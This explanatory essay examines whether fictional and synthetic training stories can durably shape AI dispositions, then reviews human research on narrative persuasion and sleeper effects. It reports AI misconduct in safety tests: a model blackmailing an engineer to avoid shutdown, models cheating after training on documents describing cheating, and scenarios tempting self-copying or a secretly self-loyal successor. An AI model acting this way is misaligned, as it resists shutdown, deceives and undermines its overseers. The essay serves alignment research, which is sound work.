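# Can stories in training data durably shape an AI system's dispositions?

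## What the question means and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on a vast amount of text, most of it written by people, including many stories about artificial intelligence. In many of these stories, the machine lies, schemes or kills to stay switched on. Some researchers suspect that models pick up habits from such text.

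Others have tried using stories to improve how models behave. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has trained models on invented stories in which an AI character behaves well. The subject became prominent after May 2025, when Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* that Claude Opus 4 had often turned to blackmail to avoid a shutdown in a fictional test scenario. Stories can be a remedy only if they change what a model does, not just what it can repeat, and if the change lasts through later training.

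### What training does with a story

Here is a very short story, made up for illustration:

> The harbour office told Tern, the program that ran the ferry timetable, that a new system would take over on Friday. Tern had the password to the backup server and could have copied itself there. It left the server alone, wrote up its notes for the new system and reported a fault it had never managed to fix.

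The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next:

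loss = −Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

After the word "It" in the third sentence about Tern, the model assigns probabilities to "left", "copied", "waited" and thousands of other continuations. Suppose "left" gets 0.20, which gives a loss of 1.61 at that position (using natural logarithms). The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "left" more likely. If the probability rose to 0.25, the loss would fall to 1.39. Nothing in this step labels Tern's choice as good. If Tern copied itself in the story instead, the same rule would make "copied" more likely.

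A single story has almost no influence when a model is trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled study of whether pretraining text about AI affects a model's conduct, *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained a model that was small by current standards, yet still used 500 billion tokens of general web text. To have a chance of producing an effect, they added synthetic documents in bulk, about 1% of the total.

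Pretraining yields a base model, which only continues documents. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares it to a very sophisticated autocomplete. Given the first two sentences about Tern, a base model will write a third, in which Tern may well copy itself. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a real example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and the model's continuation ends with David writing a lukewarm reference. They argue that writing this continuation requires some model of what Linda and David each want and believe. They call the characters that a language model can simulate "personas."

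Many developers then add a stage of midtraining. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages in which developers blend specialised text, such as code or mathematics, into the general mixture. Midtraining is shorter than pretraining and typically longer than the stages that follow. The model still predicts the next token, so it processes Tern's story just as before, but alongside less other text. Tice and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for midtraining, a tenth of what they used for pretraining, so a fixed set of stories would make up ten times as large a share of the midtraining text as of the pretraining text.

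Synthetic document fine-tuning concentrates the text further. A language model writes thousands of documents that resemble pretraining text, and the developer trains a model on them, again by next-token prediction. Researchers have used the technique mostly to implant false facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes it as writing documents from a fictional universe where the facts are true and hoping that the model absorbs them. For *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers generated 10,000 documents for each fact and trained on each document once. Tern's story would be one of thousands, set in different harbours and hospitals, with a similar choice in each. *Believe It or Not* (2025) attributes the technique's success to consistency across documents and clear reinforcement of the invented world, and finds realism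 much less important. That result concerns facts, which may be easier to implant than ways of behaving.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the assistant's replies in example conversations. Tern's story can enter this training in two ways. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used conversations in which a user asks for a story and the assistant replies with one, and computed the loss only on the reply. A developer could also leave Tern out and write a conversation in which the user tells the assistant about its replacement and the assistant hands over its notes. The character who leaves the server alone is then the Assistant, the character a post-trained model plays when it talks with users.

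The last stage, reinforcement learning, supplies no text to imitate. The model writes a reply or carries out a task with software tools, a grader scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a second model trained on human preferences or an automatic test of whether code runs. Tern's story doesn't appear in this stage, but any effect it had is in the parameters, which reinforcement learning changes again. The effect might not change if the rewards have nothing to do with passwords or replacement, but rewards for finishing a task by any means might gradually erase it.

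### Knowing, reciting, professing and doing

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations. A model trained on Tern's story may know the rule well enough to answer correctly when asked whether a program should copy itself to escape replacement. It may also recite the story word for word, or say that it would itself hand over quietly. It can do all this without having the disposition, because none of it shows how the model would act when it has a working password and a notice of replacement, or when the temptation is a rival's budget instead of a server.

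In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. They say a key risk of such documents is that a model might recite the text perfectly without acting on it. The models that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test, which is mildly reassuring. But the models differed in how much constitutional text they had trained on, so more text could have raised all three scores without better recall causing better behavior.

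The same researchers found that their models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think", and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a description of a character without fully applying it to itself. This matters particularly for stories. Tern, for example, is also a third party, and nothing in the story connects Tern to the Assistant.

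Most experiments summarise conduct as a misalignment rate, the share of test cases in which a model picks or takes the action that its developers count as harmful or disloyal. How well the rate measures conduct depends on the cases. One of Tice and colleagues' questions asks the model to design its own successor and offers two options, a successor faithful to the developers' goals or one secretly loyal to the model's own. Choosing between two written options is closer to stating a value than to acting on it. A honeypot evaluation, such as the blackmail test, comes closer to testing action because it stages a scenario with a tempting chance to misbehave. Its weakness is that a model may treat the scenario as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude read the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

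### What would count as lasting

Durability covers three separate properties, and an effect can have one without the others.

An effect can be durable in three ways. It may survive later training, which is what developers need most because every commercial model goes through post-training after any training on stories. It may also appear in situations unlike the training text. This needs checking because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios built like their honeypots lowered misbehaviour on the honeypots but not on a separate automated audit. Finally, it may hold under contrary pressure, such as examples of bad behaviour, a reward for misbehaving or a user who keeps arguing.

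Repeated pushback can expose a weakness that single questions miss. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tests models trained to accept whatever facts their prompt lists. These models held to the facts better than an ordinary model with the same prompt, but gave them up when a user pushed back over several turns. Models trained on thousands of documents about a single fact resisted this pressure better. Anthropic wants Claude's character to have this stronger kind of stability. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for values that stay the same from creative writing to technical work and that withstand role-play and persistent pressure, and it warns that merely imposed values are likely to be brittle.

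For survival through later training there is a simple measure, the share of effect retained. It needs a control model that differs only in having read no stories, and both models must go through the same later training. With C for the control's misalignment rate and S for the story-trained model's:

share retained = (C after − S after) / (C before − S before)

Suppose the control misbehaves in 60% of cases and the story-trained model in 20%, a difference of 40 points. After identical post-training, the control misbehaves in 20% of cases and the story-trained model in 10%. The difference is now 10 points, so the share of the stories' advantage retained is 25%. Both models have improved, and the story-trained one still misbehaves less often. Its fall from 20% to 10% would not, on its own, show that most of the advantage has gone.

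The measure is unreliable in two cases. If post-training brings the control's rate of misbehaviour down to 1%, there is hardly any left for the stories to prevent, so a low share could mean either that their effect vanished or that it could no longer be detected. If the first difference was only a few points, ordinary noise can change the ratio a lot.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that language models simulate characters is older than the worry that stories in training data could shape a model's dispositions. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, both in 2022. On 2 March 2025 Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about how powerful models will probably have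 bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. Turner called for a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, then small-scale comparisons of remedies, then a large trial by an AI company. Turner was criticizing the training process, and added a disclaimer after publication telling pessimists about AI not to stop sharing their views.

Readers objected that a capable enough model would discover deception by itself, no matter how clean its training text was. Turner replied that the argument was about propensity, and that a model can know about deception without being inclined to deceive. Another reader worried that giving the AI an explicit good persona would also define the opposite persona, which a hostile user could then elicit. Turner later told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty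 hypothetical".

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a longer rebuttal after hearing from critics that such scenarios might cause what they describe. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group argued that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. In the clearest experiment supporting the hypothesis, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on fake Wikipedia articles and blog posts that described Claude as habitually cheating on its tasks, and the models cheated more. The group pointed out that fine-tuning had made those documents far more salient than scattered web text, and that simple post-training removed most of the effect. Tice and colleagues start from the opposite expectation and cite work in which models drift back towards tendencies from pretraining.

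The rebuttal also included a half-serious remark that if the hypothesis were true, it would be good news, since someone could just give an AI a million stories about AIs behaving well. Aaron Silverbook set out to do something similar with a project called Hyperstition, a word for an idea that makes itself real by circulating. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the rebuttal, gave the project a $5,000 grant for about five thousand novels. In an announcement quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025), he admitted he had thought the remark was a joke.

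The original proposal, Silverbook's *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, relies on rough guesses. Silverbook guessed that a training set holds about a trillion words, that perhaps a billion of them are fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in 70% of that fiction. That leaves 300 million words about good AI, which Silverbook estimated could be doubled for about $7,000 by having models write whole books at a few dollars each. By these figures, the new books would make up 0.03% of the training set, about a thirtieth of the share that Tice and colleagues used. Silverbook also cautioned that any plan that depends on the internet being nice is already doomed.

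The five thousand novels have been written, and they retell existing plots, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion. Silverbook explains in *Silicon Morality Plays* that this was because models left to invent their own plots lost track of the story and did not know when to stop. A second collection, based on an idea of Turner's, contains forty thousand stories about benevolent beings with the placeholder name "XXF". Each story is about ten thousand words long and illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, trained a model on these stories and then told the model in its instructions that it was one of these beings.

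In *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook reports mildly positive results but gives no figures. The stories seemed to work less well than dense, repetitive text asserting that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. Silverbook became more pessimistic about using fiction to give an AI a character, and suspected the stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well.

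### Three kinds of text that pass for stories

That comparison is possible only because the researchers kept the stories separate from the assertions. Many experiments mix the two, and people discussing them tend to call all of the material "stories".

Narrative fiction has characters and events, and it usually reveals some of a character's thoughts. Tern's story is a very short example, and the Hyperstition novels are long ones. Kutasov and colleagues used fiction in this sense when they trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows the constitution. They chose fiction because narration can describe both an action and the motives behind it.

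A scenario with a choice leaves out most of this. For example, a new system takes over on Friday, you have the password, and you must choose between copying yourself and writing up your notes. Such text closely resembles the tests researchers use afterwards, so an improvement may reflect familiarity with the format. An expository document makes claims about AI directly. It might be a news report that timetable programs hand over cleanly to their successors, or an essay on why they should.

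Real datasets don't always fit these distinctions neatly. Tice and colleagues took 2,671 of their test questions and generated thousands of documents for each, in which an AI in a similar situation picks the good or the bad option. Some of these documents are fiction, such as science fiction passages and film plots, but others are written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts or textbook chapters. The texts in *Story Imprinting* have dialogue and narration but no clear plot, and their characters are human. Kutasov and colleagues also tested mixtures of stories and constitutional documents, and the total effect of a mixture cannot be credited to the stories alone.

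Researchers also don't know how much fiction a model was already trained on before an experiment begins. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, found no study that had measured the amount of narrative in pretraining data. An experimenter who adds good stories therefore can't compare the amount added with the amount already there.

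## Laboratory experiments on how stories change readers' beliefs

Psychologists also don't know how many stories a student has taken in before an experiment. They can get around this by giving a story to some students, chosen at random, and then asking all the students the same questions. Experiments since the early 1990s have fairly consistently shown that a story moves people's beliefs a little closer to its own. Psychologists explain this by attention, feeling and mental pictures, which may have no counterpart in a language model.

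### Transportation and how to measure it

The leading explanation, transportation, began as a metaphor in Gerrig's *Experiencing Narrative Worlds* (1993), which compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses sight of parts of it and comes back somewhat changed. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, psychologists at Ohio State University, made the idea measurable. Their paper *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000) defined transportation as absorption in a story through attention, imagery and feeling. A transported reader may not notice someone entering the room, and may temporarily lose touch with real-world facts that contradict the story, which would make the story's claims easier to accept.

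Older theories of persuasion dealt mainly with arguments. Someone who reads an essay in favour of final-year exams checks its claims against other things they know, and might think that the exams would help them get into graduate school. Researchers usually sorted such thoughts into those for and against the message. This was impossible with the thoughts that readers of Green and Brock's main story wrote down, such as "Horrifying" and "The sister will be emotionally scarred for life."

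The Transportation Scale consists of 15 statements that a reader rates from 1 to 7, so totals run from 15 to 105. Some are about attention, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative", which counts against transportation. Others are about emotion, and four are about whether the reader had a vivid image of a particular character or thing in the story. To check that the scale could distinguish a gripping story from a dull one, Green and Brock rewrote a story about a girl's murder so that she instead gets the giggles from a clown blowing bubbles. The rewrite kept the length and much of the imagery, but the average score fell from 74 to 62. Scores had almost no correlation with how much a person enjoys thinking (0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which supports the idea that transportation is different from careful thought.

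### "Murder at the Mall"

The first three experiments used the murder story, "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death in a shopping centre she is visiting with her college-age sister. The story reads like fiction but is a true account, adapted from Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*. Nuland was writing about the physiology of dying, and the text never states that shopping centres are dangerous or that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Green and Brock tested whether readers would draw those conclusions anyway.

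In the first experiment, 97 students read the nine pages and then answered questions about violence, psychiatric patients and justice. Students who scored above the median for transportation thought stabbings were more common than those below it did, by about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). They also favoured tighter restrictions on patients by a similar margin, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third experiment, with 274 students, the gap on violence was about 0.3 standard deviations, and the more transported readers also judged the world to be less just.

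Readers who were more transported were also more likely to agree that "crime doesn't pay", which fits less well with the other results. Green and Brock counted this as agreement with the story, because the murderer gained nothing. But they acknowledged that the sentence normally expresses belief in a just world, which they expected the story to weaken. Researchers have some freedom in deciding the moral of a story that doesn't state one.

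A more serious weakness is that all the participants in these three experiments read the story, and nobody assigned them to be absorbed in it or not. People who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this in a smaller study of 50 students, who had given their opinions five to nine weeks before reading. Earlier opinions did not predict transportation, but transportation did predict how much people's views on psychiatric patients and justice changed. This makes the reverse explanation less likely, but some third trait, such as being easily moved, could still make people both more absorbed and more persuadable.

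To settle the matter, Green and Brock had to change how absorbed people were. In the second experiment, they told some students to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader (aged nine or ten). Several students said they tried but got caught up in the story. Average transportation fell only from 71 to 65, and with 69 participants, that difference could have been due to chance.

The fourth experiment used a gentler story, "Two Were Left", in which a boy and his dog are starving on an ice floe. The boy makes a knife but cannot bring himself to kill the dog, so he throws the knife away. The dog does not attack him either. A pilot sees sunlight glint on the knife and rescues them both. Some students read the story normally, others looked for difficult words in it, and a control group read an unrelated story or none. Everyone then rated statements about loyalty and friendship on a seven-point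 scale. The control group averaged 4.50, the normal readers 4.86, and the students who looked for difficult words 4.65.

The comparison with the control group is good evidence that the story changed beliefs. The comparison between the two groups of readers shows that the reading task affected how much they changed. It is less certain that transportation was responsible, because the word-hunters reported less of it (59 against 64) but also remembered the story slightly less well. When Green and Brock adjusted for memory scores, the difference in beliefs between the two groups of readers was no longer significant. They argued that poor comprehension was an unlikely explanation, because memory scores did not predict beliefs. Their case is reasonable, but it rests on a difference of 0.21 points.

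### From absorption to belief

Green and Brock proposed three ways that transportation might make stories more persuasive. There is less evidence for each of them than there is that stories persuade.

Readers who are absorbed in a story may argue with it less. At the end of the second experiment, students went back through "Murder at the Mall" and circled any "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. Green and Brock called this "Pinocchio circling". Highly transported readers drew about 4 circles on average and the others more than 10. How much people enjoyed thinking made no difference. This is only a correlation, since a reader who finds a story implausible will probably be less absorbed in it. The sample was also too small to test whether having fewer doubts explained the change in beliefs. In a review of the field, Green and Appel (2024) still describe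 reduced resistance as a possible effect of transportation.

The second proposal is that vivid imagery makes a story resemble direct experience, which is a powerful source of attitudes. Green and Brock again had only correlations. When they split their scale into parts for thought, emotion and imagery, only the total score predicted beliefs consistently across the first three experiments. Rewriting the murder as a scene with bubbles lowered transportation while keeping much of the imagery, so imagery alone is evidently not enough to transport a reader, but that comparison didn't measure belief.

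The third possible route is through readers' feelings about the characters. Highly transported readers consistently rated Katie and her sibling more favourably, but liking the characters helped explain the link between transportation and belief for only one measure in the third experiment, the awkward item about crime not paying.

Liking a character also differs from identification, in which a reader takes on the character's point of view and shares the character's feelings. A reader can be fond of Katie without imagining being her. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) defines transportation by two components, imagination of the plot and empathy with the characters, the second of which is close to identification.

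Green and Brock came close to manipulating identification, though for another purpose. In their second and third experiments, they asked some students to read as an actor preparing a role would, and told them "You are now Joan Mason!", Katie's sister. (In the third experiment, men read about a brother called John.) These students reported trying much harder to become the character, by 47 points to 33 on a 60-point scale in the larger experiment, but they were no more transported than the others, and their beliefs did not differ reliably. This may be because trying to identify with someone is not the same as doing it, or because ordinary readers of a gripping story already identify about as much as they can.

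### False facts in fiction

Readers of "Murder at the Mall" had to infer its lessons, but in another line of experiments, characters state claims outright, some of them plainly false. Gerrig and Deborah Prentice showed in 1991 that readers of such a story became more inclined to accept assertions like "mental illness is contagious".

Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis followed this up in 1997 with stories set either at the students' own university or at another one. Students accepted weak and even blatantly false claims from the stories, but only when the setting was the other university. This suggested that people examine a story critically when they know the place it describes. Wheeler, Green and Brock reported three exact replications in *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999). Each time, readers became more accepting of what the characters said. The difference between the two settings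 did not reappear, and Wheeler and colleagues looked for an explanation in how closely students had scrutinised the stories and how much they liked thinking. The finding that stories change beliefs therefore has much better support than the finding that a familiar setting limits this effect.

Familiarity may even increase transportation, a reader's absorption in a story. For *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green had 152 students read about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion. Those who already knew something about the story's themes were more transported, as were those who found it realistic.

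In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing correct and incorrect information about the real world, then tested their general knowledge shortly afterwards. People used the stories to answer the questions, so correct statements improved their answers and incorrect ones made them worse. Reading the stories more than once strengthened both effects.

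A wrong answer on a quiz may not reflect a belief, because the name from the story may just be the first one to come to mind. But Marsh and colleagues also found that reading the stories made people more likely to think they had known the facts beforehand, even when their answers were wrong ones that people rarely gave without reading the story. They could think this while knowing they were drawing on the stories.

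Readers can pick up errors from a story even when they already know the right answer. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues tested people's general knowledge, then two weeks later gave them stories containing errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". Afterwards, people repeated errors from the stories on questions they had earlier answered correctly.

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned students that the stories might contain mistakes, but the students relied on the mistakes just as much. Making the stories easier to read, which should have left more attention free for spotting mistakes, didn't reduce the effect either. Having readers press a key whenever they came to an error reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Unlike the false notes in Green and Brock's study, this task deliberately changed how critically people read.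 The result is the best evidence in these experiments that a lack of checking contributes to the effect, though it concerns facts and not attitudes.

Gerrig and Rapp (2004), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact*, drew a similar conclusion from their own experiments. They argued that readers of fiction start by believing what they read and have to make a deliberate effort to disbelieve it, contrary to the familiar idea that they willingly suspend disbelief. On that view, a reader only has to leave a story's claims unexamined to be persuaded by them, and most people reading for pleasure have little reason to examine them.

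### Fact or fiction

Green and Brock tested whether a clear label prompts disbelief, as it should if disbelief takes effort. In all four experiments, they told some students that the story was true and others that it was invented. Across the full samples, the label made no reliable difference to transportation or to the beliefs that Green and Brock combined into indexes. In the first experiment, "Murder at the Mall" appeared either in newspaper columns, as a report from the *Akron Beacon Journal*, or in the style of a literary magazine, with a note that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. The third experiment added a version presented as a doctor's dream.

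About a third of the students in each of the first three experiments could not correctly say afterwards how their story had been labelled, even when the label appeared at the top of every page. The most common mistake was to say that a story labelled as fiction was true. Some of these students may have been giving their own opinion of the story instead of recalling the label. Others may have remembered the story vividly and taken that as a sign that it had really happened.

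Among students who remembered the label, the results were inconsistent. In the first experiment, those who thought the story was fiction gave higher estimates of violence. In the second, those who thought it was factual agreed more with its claims about psychiatric patients and about whether crime pays.

In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock had students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading and then gave them the correct answer. Only 11 of 165 got it wrong afterwards. Once again, the fiction and nonfiction groups did not differ in transportation or beliefs.

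This is often summarised as fiction persuading as well as fact, which goes further than the numbers allow. With about 80 students per label, the fourth experiment could reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.44 standard deviations. The story's whole effect, compared with the control group, was about that size. A label that cut the effect in half would more often than not have escaped notice. The safer conclusion is that calling a story fiction does not come close to cancelling its influence on a human reader. (Experiments on whether models discount text marked as fiction come later.)

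Memory researchers have tried to explain why the label matters so little. *Memory of fictional information*, a theoretical paper from 2023, proposes that a memory from a novel stays linked to the concept of fiction. In this account, that link and people's ability to recall where they learned something keep fact and fiction mostly apart, but some information still passes between them. This would fit Marsh's participants, who knew which answers had come from the stories and used them anyway.

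### How large the effects are

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled studies of whether exposure to a narrative moved people towards its point of view. Across 37 results on beliefs, from 7,376 people, the average correlation between exposure and beliefs that matched the narrative's point of view was 0.17. Their comparison of fictional and factual stories was inconclusive, much like Green and Brock's.

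A correlation of 0.17 means that if we randomly pick one person who has read a story and one who has not, the reader's belief will be closer to the story's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. This assumes that the two groups are the same size and that their answers follow a bell curve. The influence is real, but it would be hard to see in any single person.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and larger analysis, restricted to film, television, radio and podcasts. It covers 77 experimental comparisons and more than 24,000 people. The table compares the two analyses and also gives the correlations in standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size.

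| What changed | Braddock and Dillard: correlation | The same in standard deviations | Rahmani and colleagues: standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The two analyses agree fairly well, except on behaviour, where Braddock and Dillard had only five results. Rahmani and colleagues' figures include some later measurements, which the next section covers. When researchers measured outcomes straight after exposure, the average effect across all types was 0.27. Small studies did not report larger effects than big ones, as they usually would if disappointing results had gone unpublished. Rahmani and colleagues did not publish their analysis plan before seeing the data.

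The average effect was 0.32 standard deviations in laboratory experiments but 0.11 in everyday settings, where the margin of error includes zero. In a laboratory, experimenters make sure that participants pay attention.

Written stories may also be weaker than filmed ones. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 9,330 participants, put the overall correlation at 0.063. By the same comparison of two strangers, that is about 54%, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. The result for print seems at odds with the laboratory work, since Green and Brock, Wheeler and Marsh all used text. A likely reason is that the studies measured different outcomes. It is easier to change someone's answer to a question about stabbings or light bulbs than their attitude to a health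 problem or what they intend to do about it.

Van Laer and colleagues addressed transportation more directly in a meta-analysis of 132 effect sizes from 76 articles. They concluded that transportation can change feelings, beliefs, attitudes and intentions. But when researchers only measured how absorbed people were, as in three of Green and Brock's four experiments, pooling their results makes the estimated correlation more precise but doesn't show what caused it.

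None of these averages shows that the story form itself causes the effect. Most of the experiments compare a story with no message or an irrelevant one, so any change might come from the information in the story. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with the same content. The stories had a larger effect, by 0.23 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from a small disadvantage (−0.13) to a large advantage (0.60). *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, another meta-analysis on health, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions.

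Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch or listen to them at all. This advantage would matter a great deal to a health ministry broadcasting a radio drama, but it would not help an AI developer, whose model processes every document in its training data.

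## How long a story's effect lasts in people

Most of the experiments described so far tested readers soon after they finished the story. A health ministry needs the effect to last until listeners visit a clinic, so researchers have also gone back to people days, weeks or months later. By then a message has usually lost much of its influence. An analysis of 14 studies gives little support to some psychologists' view that fiction is an exception and grows more persuasive with time. The main experiment behind that view was done earlier and had only 81 participants.

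### Ordinary decay

To find out how long an attitude change lasts, researchers need at least two measurements after the message and a control group that never received it. The control group must be measured both times, because opinions can change without the message. If support for final-year exams rises by five points across a university in a month, the same rise among students who read an essay in favour of exams is not evidence that the essay persuaded them.

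Researchers can question the same people twice or different people each time. Questioning the same people makes small changes easier to detect, but participants may remember their first answers and repeat them. Using different people avoids this but requires many more participants. Some participants drop out before the second measurement, which distorts the result if they differ from those who stay.

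Alexander Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* gives two reasons why an effect might shrink. People may forget what was in the message. Or they may at first have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted and feel no such pressure weeks later, in which case part of the original change was never real.

According to the two leading general theories of persuasion, a message's effect should last longer when people think hard about it (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*). A student who works out how exams might help with getting into graduate school has a personal reason to support them, while one who agreed only because the speaker was a famous professor may have no reason left after forgetting who the speaker was. Repeating a message can help by giving people more opportunity to think about it. On these theories, a story's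 effect should wear off quickly, because readers absorbed in a plot seldom stop to weigh the story's claims.

Other messages can speed up the decay. In *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) describe earlier experiments in which people read many short messages in one session. The effects faded rapidly, particularly when the messages were on similar topics. Decay therefore depends on what people read next as well as on how much time passes. (Only the first of these could matter for a language model, whose parameters do not change between rounds of training.)

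In *How Quickly We Forget* (2013), Hill, Lo and colleagues studied advertising in the 2000 American presidential election and in state and local races in 2006. Most of the persuasive effect decayed quickly, though some of it lasted at least six weeks in the presidential campaign. They also noted that scholars seldom test how long the effects of mass communication last, and typically find rapid decay when they do. In a briefing on *what campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* voters, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman wrote that a campaign that tests its messages early may believe it is winning people over, but voters have often forgotten those messages by Election Day.

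### The sleeper effect

The first sign of an exception came during the Second World War, when Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield studied whether the US Army's *Why We Fight* films changed soldiers' opinions. As Kumkale and Albarracín recount, the researchers questioned soldiers either five days or nine weeks after showing them a film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger at nine weeks. The researchers called this delayed increase a sleeper effect.

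They offered four explanations, and the most influential was that people forget where information came from sooner than they forget the information itself. A soldier who distrusts army propaganda may dismiss a film at first, but weeks later he may remember the film's claims about the war and forget that it came from the army. Psychologists call a reason for disbelief like this a discounting cue. It can be an untrustworthy author, a note that the message is false or, in principle, a label marking it as fiction.

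In 1951 Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people the same material but attributed it to different sources. In one case, some people thought it came from a nuclear physicist and others from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. The trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first, but Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook figure based on the study, shows that the source no longer mattered after four weeks.

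Most people could still name the source after the delay, as Pratkanis and colleagues point out, so Hovland and Weiss had to change their explanation. They now proposed that the message and its source became dissociated. People still knew they had read something from *Pravda*, but thinking about the topic no longer reminded them of it. An online textbook chapter, *persuasion and attitude change*, incorrectly says that people could no longer name the source.

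### A rise, or only a smaller fall

In these early studies, the gap between the sources closed mainly because agreement with the trustworthy ones fell, while agreement with the untrustworthy ones stayed level or rose only slightly. Psychologists therefore distinguish an absolute sleeper effect from a relative one. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who received a message with a discounting cue agree with it more later than they did at first, and people who received no message show no similar rise. In a relative sleeper effect, the gap between a trusted and a distrusted source shrinks, which can happen without anyone becoming more persuaded.

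Only an absolute effect means that a message has grown stronger, and even an apparent rise can have another cause. A source may irritate readers so much that they move away from its position and later drift back to where they started, which Kumkale and Albarracín call a boomerang effect that does not persist. To rule this out, researchers have to check that people who received the cue did not initially agree with the message less than the control group did.

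When researchers looked for an absolute effect, they had trouble finding one. Thomas Cook reviewed 13 relevant experiments in 1971 and saw little evidence for it. In 1973, Noel Capon and James Hulbert advised researchers to accept that it did not exist. In a 1974 paper, Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald reported that they had run seven tests with 656 people and found only a relative effect.

Charles Gruder and colleagues argued in 1978 that most experiments had not tested the sleeper effect fairly. A fair test requires a message that is persuasive by itself and a discounting cue that completely cancels that persuasion at first. People must then stop associating the cue with the message while the message still has some influence. They obtained an absolute sleeper effect when their experiments met these conditions, but not otherwise.

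A sceptic could reply that psychologists kept changing the experiment until it gave the answer they wanted. Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues (1986) made a similar criticism in *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* They used the 40-year history of the sleeper effect as an example of confirmation bias, in which researchers revise their procedures until they get the result their theory predicts. They warned that people then apply such results too widely. The same four researchers published 17 sleeper-effect experiments two years later.

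### Seventeen experiments

Pratkanis and colleagues began with short messages praising invented brands. They named the source, either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or the manufacturer, at the top of the screen. Four such experiments produced no absolute sleeper effect, so the researchers tried naming the source after the message. In the seventh experiment, agreement with the manufacturer's messages rose significantly when the source appeared two screens later, but an almost exact repeat did not produce the rise.

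The researchers then strengthened both the message and the cue. Participants wrote down the best argument in a message before they saw who had written it, then rated how trustworthy the writer was. Even so, only five of the 26 tests in the first 16 experiments gave a significant sleeper effect, and in four of those the cue came after the message. Averaging all the tests gave a very small but statistically significant rise when the cue came after the message, and none when it came before or alongside it.

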